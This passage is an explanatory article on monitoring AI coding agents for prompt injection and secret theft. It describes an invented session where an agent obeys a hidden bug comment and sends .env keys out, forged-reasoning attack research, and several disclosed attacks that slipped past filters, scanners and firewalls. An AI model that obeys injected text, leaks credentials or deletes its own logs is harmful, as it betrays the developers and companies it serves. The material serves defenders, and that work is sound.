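# Monitoring AI coding agents in companies for prompt injection, data exfiltration and secrets in logs

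## What is a coding agent, and what is there to monitor?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself. Given a task, it reads a company's files, edits them, runs commands and calls other services until the task is complete. Examples include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Companies run these agents on proprietary code, often on a developer's own machine, where the agent can reach most of what the developer can, including passwords and keys. Monitoring means recording and checking what the agent does with that access. This is difficult because an outsider can trick an agent into leaking a key, and the leak may look much like normal programming work.

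### The loop and the harness

A language model only produces text. It can't open a file or start a program, so a second program does this for it. Developers call that second program the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages the text the model receives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through the cycle in OpenAI's version:

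1. The developer types a request. The harness adds it to a longer text, the prompt, which already holds standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions and the name of the current folder.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns either a closing message for the developer or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as a shell command or a file read.
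4. The harness carries out the tool call and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

A short request can lead a coding agent to take many actions. In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

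Step 4 matters most for security. Command output and file contents go into the same prompt as the developer's request, and Codex resends all the accumulated text each time it calls the model. When the text gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can disappear then. In Codex, the shortened version includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can use. Late in a long session, the text the model receives may therefore differ from the full history, and an investigator may be unable to read part of that text.

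The harness also applies permissions. In Claude Code's manual mode, it asks the developer before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it judges risky. Auto has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283, so most commands run without a human looking at them first. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that human approval can also fail, because developers who face constant requests get into the habit of approving them without reading.

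The harness also has an incomplete view of the agent's actions. NVIDIA's security testers point out that it can inspect a command before the command starts, but once that command launches another program, the harness can't see or control what that program does. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the harness can detect that the script ran but not which files it opened, which someone would have to work out from the code. A similar problem arises with the extra tools that many agents get from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits file and network access, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

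### Where the agent runs, and whose rights it uses

On a laptop, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal. It needs no password of its own because it starts in a session where the developer has already logged in.

This convenience also makes monitoring difficult, because the operating system records everything the agent does under the developer's account name. Elastic, which sells log-search and security software, says in a guide to auditing coding agents that endpoint security software (the monitoring program on each company machine) can't distinguish an agent running a download or editing a configuration file from the developer doing the same. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports the same problem with the company's own detection software on Windows, where some agent activity looks like normal use and some looks like a live intruder.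 A detection rule can therefore miss an agent that has gone wrong or raise the alarm over one that is installing packages.

The company's code history has the same gap, because a developer can run an agent locally and submit the result under their own name. This case motivates *AgenTag* (2026), a study of how to recognise an agent's work from its style. Claude Code adds attribution lines to the changes it submits, but a setting removes them. *AgenTag* also notes that an instruction in a project file telling the agent to write in a plain human style could make recognition less accurate.

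Agents also run in automated build jobs, which a company's servers start to compile and test the code whenever someone changes it. No developer is watching as these jobs run, and the agent can use whatever credentials the job has.

The third place an agent can run is a vendor's cloud. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, runs in an ephemeral, firewalled environment, according to GitHub's product card. This means a temporary machine with restricted network access. *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent* explains that the agent can push code to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own work. Its changes list Copilot as author and the developer as co-author, and they include a signature and a link to the session log, so an auditor can see that an agent did the work and who asked for it. This is slightly less clear for scheduled automations, because GitHub attributes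 their work to whoever set them up, and that person may not have been working when the automation ran.

A company can also host one agent for everybody and give it shared credentials. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes how an employee with no access to a repository can then get its contents by asking the agent, which has wider rights. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights steers into acting for them. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives a hypothetical case involving a purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed each action. The agencies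 recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal doesn't have its own identity unless the company sets one up.

### Prompt injection and the three dangerous conditions

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model, for instance in the chat window of a public help service. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text somewhere the system will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it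 from jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to produce something its vendor forbids.

NVIDIA's testers regard indirect prompt injection as the main threat to coding agents. That makes sense, since the people typing to a company's agent are mostly the company's own staff, while the agent reads material from many sources. The testers say an attacker can leave text in code repositories, proposed changes, change history, project instruction files and replies from MCP servers. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* adds that such files need not contain malware because ordinary sentences are enough, so a scanner that looks for malicious code may find nothing.

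David C explains why a model can obey a stranger's instructions by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a similar problem in databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data so strictly that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Harnesses do label the parts of a prompt, and Codex assigns each item a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the model can still follow instructions in an item that should carry little weight. David C describes this kind of training as an attempt to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. If he is right, some attacks will get through whatever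 precautions a company takes, so it needs a way to detect them.

Following a stranger's instruction isn't always harmful. For theft, Willison identifies three conditions that have to hold together:

- The agent can reach private data. For this subject the most valuable kind is a secret, meaning a credential that grants access, such as a password, an API key (which one program uses to identify itself to another) or a token.
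- Outsiders' text can reach the agent.
- The agent can send data out. Willison's word for the theft itself is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of the company.

This kind of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. If the agent has no access to secrets or other private data, it has nothing worth sending. If it reads only what trusted colleagues wrote, an outsider can't give it instructions. If it has no way to send data outside the company, the stolen key stays inside.

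A coding agent on a laptop tends to meet all three conditions from the moment it starts. NVIDIA notes that developers' machines hold plenty of secrets, often in the folder where the agent is working. Bug reports and web pages supply text from outsiders. Willison says that data can leave through any tool able to make a web request, even if the tool only loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. GitHub narrows all three conditions for its cloud agent by limiting the agent's credentials, withholding comments written by people who can't write to the repository, and restricting network access with a firewall.

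Willison's test covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send data out could still delete files or insert a flaw in the code if it followed instructions in an outsider's text.

### An invented session

The following session is made up, but current agents take every step in it. Ines is a developer at a payments company with a public bug tracker.

1. Ines asks the agent on her laptop to fix bug 412, in which an exported spreadsheet loses its last row.
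2. The agent runs a command that fetches the bug report and its comments. One comment comes from an account that nobody at the company knows. On the web page it reads like a helpful note on how to reproduce the fault. Its raw text also contains a passage that the page doesn't display, and this passage instructs the agent to send the project's settings to an outside address as part of the diagnosis.
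3. The agent reads the export code and its tests. Then it reads .env, a file of settings and keys, which here contains the database password and the API key for a payment service.
4. The agent runs a command that makes a web request to the outside address, with the contents of .env inside it.
5. The agent corrects the export code, runs the tests, which pass, and tells Ines that it has fixed the bug.

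GitHub's cloud agent would probably never have received that comment, because GitHub strips out text hidden in this way. Ines's agent fetched the raw text directly, without that filter.

Hardly any of these steps looks wrong on its own. Developers' tests often need the settings in .env, and agents routinely make web requests to download packages. The bug is fixed, so Ines has no reason to scroll back through the session. The theft is visible in the order of events. The agent read a stranger's comment, then opened a file of secrets, then sent a request to an address the project has never used.

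Somebody needs records to see that order. An event is a single structured log entry, such as one showing that a command ran at a given time and succeeded. A trace links events so that a reader can follow one task from Ines's request to the final message. The transcript is the stored text of the session, with her request, the model's output and everything the commands returned. Claude Code saves its transcripts as plain text files on the developer's machine. Ines's transcript would be very useful because it would contain the hidden passage, but it could well contain the database password too, which would create a new security risk. Large companies usually gather logs from many machines in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which searches them together and raises alerts.

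### Stopping an action, raising an alert, leaving evidence

In a July 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists logs of an agent's actions, alerts for unusual behaviour, and ways to interrupt or halt the agent. These have quite different requirements, though people tend to call them all monitoring.

Step 4 has to be blocked before it runs, so the agent must wait for the decision, and every mistaken block delays a developer who was doing nothing wrong. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company handles its own agents' network traffic. Expected destinations are allowed, known bad ones are blocked, and unfamiliar ones need approval. A rule like this would have caught Ines's agent when it tried to reach the outside address. Whether it would have kept the keys from leaking depends on who or what reviews the request, and how carefully.

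An alert that comes a few minutes late can still be useful, because the company can replace the stolen keys, but it needs enough context for an analyst to judge it quickly. OpenAI says that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as which program started or which connection it attempted, and the defender has to work out why. OpenAI therefore pairs them with Codex's own logs. When endpoint software flags something odd, a second AI agent reviews the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any network blocks, and sends its analysis to the security team. In Ines's case, the endpoint log would show her account contacting a strange address, which could have many explanations. With the agent's log as well, an analyst could see that the bug report came first. David C suggests monitoring failed tool calls too, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the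 wording right.

Companies use evidence to investigate an incident afterwards. Suppose the payment service reports, six weeks later, that somebody in another country is using the company's key. The company then has to find out which secrets leaked, when, and through whose comment. For this, the records must be complete and protected from tampering, but how quickly they arrive hardly matters. The six agencies advise companies to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete logs until a human approves it. In one of their scenarios, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. Transcripts on laptops face the same risk, because they are stored in the developer's home folder and the agent runs commands with the developer's rights. Unless something blocks it, an injected instruction could make the agent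 delete the record of its own session.

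## How does prompt injection make a coding agent give up secrets?

The comment that misled Ines's agent reached the model as command output, and the harness labelled it as such. A model is supposed to use command output as information and never obey instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the internals of several models to find out why this fails. It concludes that a model judges who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds, so the label does little to stop the model from obeying a stranger who writes like a user.

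### How a model mistakes data for an instruction

Harnesses use tags to mark the role of each part of a prompt. Ye and colleagues use five roles: the standing instructions, the user, the model's private reasoning, its replies, and tool output.

To measure which role a model perceives, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal values as it processes each token. In ordinary conversations, text with the user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn the style and ignore the tag. The researchers avoided this by putting the same passages of web text inside each of the five tags. Only the tag differed, so the probe could learn only the trace that a tag leaves in the model. They then defined a score for how strongly the model treats a token as part of its own reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT):

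CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h_t)

Here h_t is the model's internal state at token t, and the probe outputs the probability. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the corresponding scores for the user and tool roles.

The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The reasoning passages had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct tags and 83% with every tag removed. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the passages still had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%. The probes had learned from tags alone, but they responded to style. This suggests that the model stores "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing.

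For a coding agent, the important case is text that sounds like a user but arrives through a tool. In three models, such text had a Userness of 79% to 88% and a Toolness of only 9% to 18%. A bug comment phrased like a developer's request therefore looks to the model much like a real request from a developer.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this confusion leads to obedience. Their attack, CoT Forgery, adds invented reasoning in the style of the target model. It succeeded about as often with absurd reasoning (60%) as with plausible reasoning (63%), so its success apparently didn't depend on the models evaluating the argument. When another model rewrote the reasoning to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where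 they measured the most.

A model can still refuse an injection without knowing where the text came from, if it has learned in training that requests for .env files are often attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on this kind of recognition, which would explain why models do well on published tests but badly against people who write new attacks. An agent that mistakes a stranger's words for the developer's may also write in its transcript that it did what the user asked, so an investigator needs a separate record of where each piece of text came from.

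### Where hostile text gets in

On a public GitHub project, anybody with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). Their titles, descriptions and comments can end up in an agent's prompt. GMO Flatt Security gives the example of a workflow that runs Claude Code on issues to find duplicates. Unless the project supplies another token, the agent gets the default permissions of Anthropic's GitHub app. GMO Flatt Security considers these permissions powerful enough to be a risk when outsiders can write the input.

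Tools from MCP servers open two more routes, one of which is the data they return. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* describes a flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies host code and track work. An attacker with access to a single project can put instructions in a pull request's description that are hidden from a human reviewer on the web page but still reach the agent. The agent works with the reviewer's permissions, so it can then act in any project the reviewer can open.

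Injected instructions can also come from a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when to use the tool. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* describes a hypothetical case from Microsoft in which an outside supplier's tool keeps its visible name and summary while its description changes. The new description contains an instruction for a finance agent to attach unpaid invoices to a routine request. The agent still completes its task, so the user may notice nothing. Plugins that include their own instructions and tools carry a similar risk.

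Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are a more direct route, because they tell the agent how to work on a project. The ASSET Research Group used one in its Ghostcommit demonstration. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, the group first proposed a change with a plain-text instruction to leak the project's .env file. Two AI code reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught it immediately and rated it high severity. The group then moved the instruction into an image and had AGENTS.md refer to the image. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) points out that a human reviewer may read the code and skip the picture. An investigator who searches only the text of the project's history would also miss the instruction.

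### Comment and Control: three agents on GitHub

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for automated jobs, and projects use it to run coding agents on new issues and pull requests. The jobs often keep keys in environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed an attack, which he calls Comment and Control, on three such agents. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his disclosure.

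The simplest case involved Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, and the agent had shell access and all the job's environment variables. When Guan put instructions in a title, the agent found an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, and the job posted them in a comment as if they were a security finding. They also appeared in the job's log. Guan considers the log a stealthier way to extract secrets, because an attacker can read it and maintainers rarely check it.

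He injected instructions into Google's Gemini CLI Action through the title and comments of an issue, and the agent published its own API key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected. GitHub filtered sensitive variables out of the agent's shell, scanned its changes for secrets and restricted its network access with a firewall. Guan got past all three by opening an issue with a harmless visible request and hidden instructions, which a maintainer would then assign to Copilot. The filter didn't cover other programs on the same machine, whose variables the agent could read. The scanner didn't recognise the tokens in the form the agent saved them in. The firewall didn't stop the agent from sending GitHub a file with four credentials in its pull request, because a coding agent has to be able to send files there.

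In Guan's test, Copilot received hidden text from an issue, although GitHub's documentation says that GitHub removes such text before Copilot gets it. Either GitHub added the filter after the test or the filter did not catch text hidden in this way.

The vendors accepted the reports but did not treat the underlying problem as theirs to solve. Anthropic rated its case 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100 and blocked the command Guan had used, but said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection." Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it, paid $500 and called the exposure an architectural limitation that it was working to restrict. According to Kelly, who cites The Register, none of the three assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Companies that rely on that catalogue would not have heard about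 the problem.

Not every project was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project. Some projects override this default.

Guan warned that blocking one command wouldn't be enough, since other commands can read the same variables. Microsoft (2026) found a similar gap in a related product, Claude Code Action. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool could still open a system file that contained them. Anthropic blocked access to such files in Claude Code 2.1.128.

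### Novee: the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds agents for automated security testing, attacked the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own code. With these targets, the companies could hardly blame a customer's mistakes. He published the findings in late July 2026 and explained them at the Black Hat conference in August. Ben Arent's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe each attack.

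Anthropic's agent fell three times over about three months, each time by a route that the previous fix had left open:

- First, Meged opened an issue and mentioned the agent in it. The harness approved some code-management commands in advance, after 23 checks for hidden commands. One approved command had an option that could start another program, and the checks missed it. All the workflow's secrets were within reach. Anthropic removed most of the agent's shell access.
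- The harness also approved a list of read-only commands automatically. A second, shorter list restricted commands to the project folder, so some could read files anywhere on the machine. Anthropic replied that it had never meant this restriction as a security barrier. Meged then showed that a reporting feature would publish the results, secrets included, on the job's summary page. Anthropic closed that exit.
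- Finally, Meged used the agent's web tool, which could open about 98 well-known sites without asking. One of them was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. The site counts certain requests as downloads and displays the totals, so an attacker could direct the agent's requests in a pattern and read the secret from the public counters.

OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, covers the Hugging Face route. It lists Claude Code versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163 as affected and rates the flaw's severity as medium (6.0). Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* attributes the report of the flaw to Novee.

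Meged says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* that this last method involved "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs." But the agent still had to contact Hugging Face many times, and if the company kept a network log or a record of the agent's tool calls, those requests would appear in it. Each request would look like a normal lookup, so an analyst would have to notice the pattern. Wiz recommends watching the web tool's requests for this reason.

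A more serious case involved Google's Gemini CLI. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, describes two faults. When no person was present, the agent automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. In the mode that approves every tool call, it also ignored detailed limits on commands, so a project that had tried to allow only one harmless command allowed all of them. Google's own project ran the agent on every new issue, and anyone could open one. According to Arent's notes, a single issue was enough to obtain the job's secrets and permission to change the code. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum, and redesigned how the program decides what to trust. The advisory warns that the new rules may break some existing workflows.

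At OpenAI, a workflow for finding duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read the issue under strict limits, and an ordinary program checked its answer. The second run had access to a GitHub token. Meged got the first run to write an AGENTS.md file, which the second run loaded as instructions. The check still passed because the first run's answer was fine. OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate folders, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to its list of protected files. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors have patched all of these flaws.

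### A repository with nothing to find

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (2026), by Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, demonstrates the attack on a developer's laptop. A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent installs the project's packages and tries to use the project, but one package stops with an error message that names a setup command. The agent runs that command. A setup script looks up a short text in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and runs the text as a command. This gives the attacker a remote shell, which is a live command line on the laptop with the developer's permissions.

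The harmful command is never in the repository, so a scan of the files finds only a script that looks up a setting. The attacker can also change the command at any time without touching the code. The script prints two lines on the developer's screen, stating that it is initialising the platform and that the environment is ready.

The remote shell has to connect to the attacker's server, and a log of outgoing connections should include that connection. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore seem too pessimistic when they say that network monitoring detects only a name lookup. The agent's transcript would show the error message and the setup command, and combined with the connection log, it could link the project to the intrusion.

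Better role perception might not have prevented this, because the agent did roughly what the developer had asked. A developer following the same setup notes by hand would have run the same command. Using the agent mainly removed the chance that someone would read the script first.

The table compares Mozilla's demonstration with the GitHub cases. The last column includes places where traces should exist, even if the researchers didn't examine them.

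| Case | Entry point | Secret within reach | Way out | Vendor's response | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, Claude Code Security Review (April) | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Comment or job log | Blocked one command, paid $100 | Pull request page, job log |
| Comment and Control, Gemini CLI Action (April) | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini API key | Public comment | Paid $1,337 | Issue page |
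| Comment and Control, Copilot agent (April) | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials | File in a pull request | Closed, reopened, paid $500 | Raw text of the issue, committed file |
| 0DIN, Claude Code (June) | Setup notes and an error message | Anything the developer's account can read | Remote shell | Hall and Engelbrecht report none | Transcript, DNS log, connection log |
| Novee, Claude Code Action (July) | Issue | Secrets of the workflow | Job summary, later public download counts | Three rounds of fixes | Job summary, record of web requests |
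| Novee, Gemini CLI (July) | Issue | Secrets of the workflow, write access to the code | Commands that the limits should have blocked | Redesigned its trust rules | Issue page, record of commands |
| Novee, Codex (July) | Issue | GitHub token | Second Codex run | Separated the jobs | AGENTS.md in the job's folder |

### Attacks outside the laboratory

All the cases in the table are researchers' demonstrations, although Meged's took place on live projects. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists no known exploitation of the Hugging Face flaw, but that assessment dates from the day the entry appeared, so it doesn't cover any later attacks.

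Real attackers are at least experimenting with prompt injection. Microsoft describes someone who hid instructions in an issue on a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where a bot could search the code, read files and propose changes without supervision. The instructions were meant to plant code in the project, not to steal keys. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to find out which instructions worked.

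In August 2025, attackers stole secrets from real victims by publishing poisoned versions of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed one, a script searched the machine for keys. It also started coding agents it found there, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and prompted them to look for sensitive files. The script then uploaded the results to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The incident became known as "s1ngularity", after the name of those repositories.

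The attackers' program was already running on the machine and sent instructions directly to the agent, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection. A package installer starting a coding agent would be a useful clue for defenders, because it has few innocent explanations. The agents were convenient for the attackers but not necessary. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages the following month, found its victims' secrets with an ordinary scanning program.

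### How often does injection succeed?

Whether a prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on how much effort the attacker makes. Ye and colleagues gave an agent shell access, a .env file and the task of summarising a web page, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. They ran 100 attacks on six OpenAI models. A standard injection, a fake user command in the page, succeeded 0–2% of the time on five models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model.

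Unlike a determined attacker, the researchers didn't adjust their attacks after a failure. They cite 2025 work in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect safety scores. All six models in the researchers' own tests also date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models companies use now.

Even a low success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a text once will often refuse it again, but an attacker can learn from each failure. Repeated failures leave traces, which is a good reason to follow David C's advice and monitor them.

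How often an attack succeeds also depends on the agent's task. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes CIPR, a benchmark for attacks through poisoned repositories, created by researchers at Zhejiang and Tsinghua universities. It covers 1,920 test runs on 20 repositories in four programming languages. The agent had to set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or work on a feature. With the same model, repository and hostile text, the attack's success rate differed by a factor of 4.5 between tasks. A company therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of work applies to the rest.

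eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites a study that tested coding editors, including GitHub Copilot, with 314 hostile texts and found success rates of up to 84%, the highest figure in this area. These rates count harmful commands that ran, whether or not a secret left the company afterwards.

### Is the harness or the model at fault?

Meged blames the harness. "In every case, prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism," he told Help Net Security. In his view, a harness classifies something as safe early on, and a later component relies on that classification where it no longer holds. For example, a harness might allow a command because it only reads a file, then publish the result. It might also allow requests to a website because it is well known, even though an attacker can post there and count the visits.

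The repairs support his view, since each one closed the route he had used by changing the harness. Google's flaw would be a serious bug in any program, because the software didn't enforce a limit that an operator had set. Vaughan interprets the CIPR results similarly, treating poisoned repositories as a problem of how companies configure the harness. That slightly overstates the results, because the developer, more than the harness, determines the task.

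But all of Meged's attacks started with a model that followed a stranger's instructions. If the model had treated the issue as data, he could not have exploited the faults in the harness. His argument is more convincing as advice about what to fix first. Vendors can correct a list of approved commands within weeks, while Ye and colleagues' results suggest that no model yet reliably separates a user's words from a stranger's. Meged also works for a company that sells this kind of testing, so he has a commercial reason to direct attention to the harness. Anthropic's three rounds show that repairing the harness can take several attempts, even for a vendor that responds each time.

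He warns that a company that monitors only the prompt will miss the moment when one approved step feeds into the next. In the Codex case, the program that checked the first run's answer found no problem, but the sign of trouble was a new AGENTS.md file in the folder. To reconstruct these attacks, an investigator needs to know what the agent read, which commands the harness approved and why, what those commands returned, and where the results went.

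## What do coding agents record about themselves?

The harness carries out every tool call, so it can easily record what the agent did and what each call returned. Claude Code and Codex can both send these records to a company's own systems through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting monitoring data, but the export is off by default in both. Without it, a company may have only the transcripts on developers' machines, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. If the payment service reports a stolen key six weeks after Ines's session, her transcript has probably been deleted.

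Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes Claude Code's export down to single fields, including several ways in which a record can be missing or incomplete.

### Metrics, events and traces

Claude Code can export three kinds of data, each with its own switch.

Metrics are running totals of things such as sessions, tokens, cost, commits and changed lines of code. Claude Code sends them every minute by default. They are useful for budgeting, and a sudden jump in token use can be an early sign of trouble. But nobody could find Ines's theft in them, because it would have added only a few cents to the day's cost.

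Claude Code logs an event for each prompt, model request, permission decision and completed tool call, and sends new events every five seconds. All the events that follow from one prompt have the same prompt.id, so an analyst can retrieve them with a single filter. Anthropic advises sorting events by time and using their sequence numbers only to break ties, because the numbering restarts when a developer resumes a session. Each tool call also has an identifier that appears in both the events and the transcript, so a company that keeps both can match them, though the transcript's format may change with any update.

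Traces arrange the same work as a tree. The top span covers one prompt, and below it is a span for each model request and tool call. Each tool call has two spans under it, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. If the agent starts a subagent (a second agent that handles part of the task), the subagent's spans appear under the call that started it. Traces are still in beta and must be turned on with an extra setting.

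The permission span could help investigators because it shows how long the wait for permission lasted. A developer who approved a long command in half a second probably didn't read it. Claude Code also passes the trace's identifier to the shell commands it starts, so a company's own scripts can add their spans to the same trace, though an attacker's program has no reason to do so.

### What the events contain

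The event below is roughly what Claude Code would send after step 4 of Ines's session, when the agent sent the keys to the outside address. It uses Anthropic's field names, invented values and the default content settings.

```
claude_code.tool_result
  event.timestamp          2026-10-05T09:14:31Z
  user.email               ines@example.com
  session.id               (identifier)
  prompt.id                (identifier)
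  tool_name                Bash
  success                  true
  duration_ms              640
  decision_source          config
  tool_input_size_bytes    187
  tool_result_size_bytes   2
```

The record shows that Ines's agent ran a shell command, that the command was approved automatically, and that it succeeded. It includes the sizes of the command and its output, but not their text.

These are the events that matter most for security:

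- `user_prompt` gives the length of the request and withholds the text. Claude Code also logs this event for turns it starts on its own, so it doesn't prove that a person typed something.
- `tool_decision` shows whether the harness accepted or rejected a tool call, and whether the decision came from configuration, a person or a hook. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set point, for example before each tool call.
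- `tool_result` is the event above. Claude Code doesn't send one for a rejected call, so an analyst looking for blocked attempts has to search the decisions.
- `permission_mode_changed` gives the old mode, the new mode and usually the cause, such as a keyboard shortcut. It withholds nothing by default, so a company can always see a switch to the mode that skips permission prompts.
- `mcp_server_connection` shows that an MCP server connected, disconnected or failed, and whether its configuration came from the user or the project. It withholds the server's name. When the agent calls a server that the user configured, the tool appears only as "mcp_tool". In the Azure DevOps attack, the default events would show that the agent used some outside tool, with no sign that it had moved into another project.
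- `plugin_installed` and `plugin_loaded` show which plugins a developer adds and which ones are active when a session starts. Claude Code replaces the names of third-party plugins with a placeholder. `plugin_loaded` also has a hash, a fixed code computed from the names of the plugin and its marketplace, so a company can notice a plugin that exists on only one machine. The hash doesn't depend on the version, and a poisoned update to a familiar plugin would look the same as before.

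The `hook_registered` event records where each hook came from, including the project's own settings, which is worth checking after someone opens an unfamiliar repository. The `compaction` event records when each compaction happened, which an investigator needs to know to work out which text the model still had in its context.

A company can only partly follow David C's advice to watch for failed attacks using these events. `api_refusal` records a request that the model refused outright. But if the model notices a hidden instruction, ignores it and keeps working on the bug, it produces no special event, so the company won't learn that somebody tried an attack.

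### What the content settings add

Companies can add the missing text with a handful of settings:

| Setting | What it adds | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Text of prompts | Also turns on replies, unless the next setting forbids it |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | Text of the agent's replies | 60 KB per reply |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Shell commands, file paths, web addresses, error messages, names of MCP servers and plugins | Shell commands complete; other arguments 512 characters each and about 4,000 in total |
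| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents, command output, results from MCP and web tools | Traces only; 60 KB per item |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Everything the harness exchanges with the model, except the model's private reasoning | 60 KB per event, or complete in files on the machine |

The tool details setting probably gives a security team the most useful information for the least risk. With it on, the event for step 4 contains the whole command, including the outside address, and an earlier event shows that the agent opened .env. Anthropic turns the setting on in its example of sending events to a SIEM. Commands can also contain passwords, so even this setting can put secrets in the log.

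It wouldn't show why the agent did any of this. The hidden passage was in the output of the command that fetched the bug report, and command output is recorded only when the tool content setting is on. Claude Code puts that output only in traces, so a company that sends just events to its SIEM would not receive the passage. An analyst could look for it in the bug report, unless the attacker has deleted the comment.

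The size limits matter most for long texts. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the event for writing it contains at most 512 characters of the script, and the event for running it contains only the command that started it. The tool content setting raises the 512-character limit to 60 KB. A long web page can exceed that too, and the injected passage may be in the part that Claude Code cut off. Claude Code marks shortened tool output and gives its original length, and a company can raise the limit if its log system accepts larger values.

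### What stays missing

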